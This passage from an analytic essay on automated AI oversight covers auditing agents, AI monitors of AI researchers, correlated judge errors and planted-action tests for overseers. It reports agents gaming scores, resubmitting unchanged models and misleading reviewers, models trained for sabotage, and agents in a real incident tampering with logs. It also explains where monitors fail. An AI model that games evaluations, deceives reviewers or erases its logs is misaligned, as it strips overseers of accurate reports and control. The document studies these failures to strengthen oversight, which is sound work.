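The estimates already assume that developers use the best number of intermediate steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models are easier to manage, but every step has to work. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time. Risk also accumulates across generations of models. If each new generation brought a 5% chance of a permanent failure, the chance of at least one failure would pass 50% by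 the 14th generation.

These numbers are a poor basis for predicting what will happen at a real company, because the games were simple, the researchers had instructed the opponents to misbehave, and the models are now old. The study is better evidence that the size of the gap matters, and that results from one kind of oversight are little help in predicting results from another.

### Agents that audit models

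An automated overseer can also examine a model before anyone uses it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built in 2025 and tested on models with implanted faults. One agent wrote tests for behaviour that a researcher had specified, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. Another held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

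The third agent had to investigate a model and work out what was wrong with it, without a description of the fault. It succeeded 13% of the time, according to an online summary also called *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A technical blog post, *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*, gives its success rate as 42%, apparently because it counts the pooled findings of many investigations. The three agents' scores measure different things, but they fit a pattern seen throughout this research, in which AI is much better at finding a problem when it has been told what to look for.

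Auditing agents used to be hard to compare because each research team invented its own test models. Anthropic says the lack of a standard testbed had held back progress on basic questions, such as which tools are worth using. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It also reports that an agent could fail to make good use of a tool's clues about the hidden behaviour, even when those clues were accurate. A better detection tool may therefore achieve little until someone has tested it with the agent that will use it.

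Anthropic has also tested the audit it carries out before releasing its models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an auditing agent five models to examine. The pair identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones.

The experiment shows that the audit can catch saboteurs, but an audit that caught only half of them would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would catch models that do.

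### AI researchers and their AI monitors

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair faulty models. The agents worked on ten kinds of fault, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. They received scores on several tests but couldn't see the questions.

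The best-scoring method improved the model on all ten faults, even on a test hidden from the agents. The researchers also paid 28 experienced people to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. On average, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of about 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

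In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit for the ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the agents had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate their success.

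The experiment also used AI monitors to oversee its own agents. Before each training run, one Opus 4.8 monitor read the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of it. Afterwards, a monitor scanned all 1,601 records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reread every suspicious one in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had made training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. A few agents did more than one of these. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

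No team of people could have read all those records so cheaply. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitors found, and they could have missed more than that. The same model, Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so if it accepted a trick in one job, it might well accept it in the others. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

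Even honest agents could mislead their overseers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague questions with no reliable test. AI agents doing this research might produce convincing work that repeats the same kind of error, and neither people nor other agents would notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that existing tests can measure, and they don't claim that their results extend to research that is harder to check.

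### AI readers in a real investigation

The Hugging Face investigation was much less controlled than these experiments. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the three investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. They reported that the AI agents that did most of their reading had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

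Semafor reports that an analysis agent failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. The attacker was using them as part of an attempt to fool Hugging Face. Another AI analyst then suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

Ryan Greenblatt, who did much of the analysis, wrote that the AI readers' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often lacked important details. The AI readers were about as capable as the agents they were studying, so the gap in ability that worried Engels and colleagues can't explain these problems. The readers seem to have lacked context that any human investigator would have had, including what sort of board it was.

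The same approach has worked better on simpler material. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, used an AI tool to analyse 2,184 records of agents taking standard tests. The tool helped reveal agents taking shortcuts, including one that found the answer on the test's own web page. A person can confirm a finding like that in a minute, but it is far harder to confirm a claim about what 700 agents were trying to achieve together over several days.

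Having only six days was also part of the problem, because the investigators could not read much of the evidence themselves or build and test better tools in that time. METR acknowledges that fully investigating an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The case is reasonable evidence that relying on AI readers in a hurry is risky, but weaker evidence of what they could do with months of preparation.

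### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Many people object to automated oversight mainly because the overseer may have the same faults as the system it oversees. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that the two are often the same model with different instructions, or two versions from the same laboratory. In that case, they are likely to share weaknesses.

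There is good evidence from simpler tasks that different AI judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared an automated judge called Jev with a panel of three large language models. In 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confident and wrong, the panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer. The official answer may have been mistaken in some of these cases, but probably not in all of them.

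Panels of judges suffer from the same weakness. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. If K judges vote and ρ measures how closely their errors agree, the random variation in the panel's error is proportional to

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For a single judge this equals 1. With three judges whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), it falls to 0.33. If ρ is 0.8, it falls only to 0.87 with three judges and to 0.80 with a hundred. As in the earlier calculation about committees that read the same report, adding judges does little to remove the errors they share.

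The obvious remedy is to use an overseer from a different developer. *SLMJury* gives no sign that variety is easy to find among the best judges, but *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found large differences when three judges looked for improper shortcuts in the same 300 solutions to science problems. Models from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Switching models could therefore nearly double or nearly halve the number of alarms a company gets. The two models with similar rates weren't necessarily right, since all the judges tended to miss shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them.

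In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models.

An overseer from another company may be less capable than the developer's newest model and would then miss more bad actions. Nobody has shown in general whether it is better for an overseer to be more capable or more different. A developer could find out for its own systems by testing several candidates on the same set of known bad actions and comparing which ones each missed. It should choose the pair that together misses the fewest, which may not include the candidate that performs best alone.

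Futurium's article goes much further and claims that no arrangement of monitors can help until the underlying models become reliable. This is too pessimistic, because a rule that blocks internet access doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, and an overseer that catches 90% of harmful actions is still useful. The article is more persuasive as a criticism of companies that treat a clean report from an automated monitor as proof of safety.

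### Who is responsible for a missed alarm

The same article warns that automation can leave nobody responsible for a failure. An overseer approves an action, a person signs the record without really examining it, and the company shows the paperwork to a regulator. If something goes wrong, everyone can point to a check that somebody else was supposed to make. The article gives the example of a radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings in a shift and is legally liable for work that nobody could do properly.

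A reader of Chandel's article similarly objects that building governance into the governed system removes the separation of powers. Chandel replies that people would still write the rules and the software would only apply them. That is a good answer for a rule such as a spending limit, but it is less convincing when the overseer is an AI model, because much of the judgement lies in deciding whether an action counts as sabotage.

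A company can reduce the confusion by making a named person responsible for each setting. In the example above, the overseer missed 30 harmful actions a day on the less sensitive setting, instead of ten. A manager would have chosen that setting, probably to save staff time. If the company has to record who chose it and what they expected the overseer to miss, it will be harder to blame the software later.

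### A test for the overseer

There is no agreed standard for how reliable an automated overseer should be, or even for how to measure its reliability. *AuditBench* is a useful start for overseers that examine a model, but monitoring thousands of agents at work is a different task.

As with human evaluators, the most direct test would be to plant known harmful actions in a copy of the system, where they can do no damage, and count how many the overseer catches. If it caught 90 out of 100, its true miss rate for actions of that kind would probably lie between 5% and 18%. If it caught all 100, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted actions with no misses.

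The tester should also report false alarms, because an overseer that flags every action would miss nothing. The time from an action to a person's response is also useful to measure. At OpenAI on 27 June, the alarm worked but people let the agents continue, so a test of the overseer alone would have given a reassuring result.

The results would go out of date whenever the company changed the overseer, its instructions or the agents it watches. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible so that auditors can repeat them consistently. Tests that use planted actions should be fairly easy to automate, provided the testers keep making new actions. If a developer trained its overseer on an earlier test, the overseer could pass that test mainly by remembering it.

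### Who should own, run and test it

The developer probably has to run the overseer that blocks actions, because that overseer needs full access to the agents' work and must respond before an action takes effect, which leaves no time to wait for an outside firm's decision. But if the developer also owns the only overseer, sets its sensitivity and grades its tests, the overseer makes oversight faster without making it more independent.

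A better division would separate three jobs.

| Job | Who should do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful actions immediately | The developer | It has reasons to make the overseer less sensitive |
| Read the same records with a separate overseer | An outside reviewer | Access to secrets |
| Plant test actions and publish both overseers' results | A body that sells neither overseer | Making the tests realistic |

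The outside reviewer's overseer could be slower, because it wouldn't have to approve each action. Ideally it would use a model from another company. A developer won't want to send its internal records to a competitor, but the reviewer could run a freely downloadable model on the developer's own computers. This would keep the review independent and the records private, though such models are usually somewhat less capable.

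Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This might let outsiders learn from customer data or a secret design without seeing it. But the quality of the summary depends on the model that writes it, and if the developer controls that model, the reviewer is again relying on the developer's account. The model would need planted tests too.

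Brundage and colleagues propose that an "auditor of auditors" do this testing. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. It could hold the planted cases so that neither the developer nor its reviewer would know them in advance. No such body exists for frontier AI yet.

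Continuous outside review would need several things that the autumn's agreements mostly don't provide:

- A live copy of the agents' records that neither the agents nor the developer can alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had tried to tamper with logs.
- Every alarm, including those that staff dismissed, and a history of changes to the overseer's settings.
- The right to plant test actions without warning the staff who handle alarms.
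- Someone at the company who will answer at any hour and has the authority to stop the agents.
- Money and access that don't run out when a project ends or a report displeases the company.

METR's October proposal covers part of this, including access to code and infrastructure. The short projects at OpenAI may reveal faults in the monitoring, but they can't show whether it still works a year later. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team.

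Staffing would limit any outside team. Even the better overseer in the example produces 1,090 alarms a day, enough work for 11 people, and METR has six people at Anthropic for all its work there. Outsiders would have to focus on a small share of the alarms, perhaps starting with serious ones that the company's staff had dismissed, such as the alert of 27 June.

Planted tests can check the outside overseer without requiring an endless chain of further overseers, because a tester who planted an action knows the right answer and doesn't need to be smarter than the overseer. The testers would also need to build new cases from real failures, and could start with the AI analyst that mistook a message board for a board of directors.
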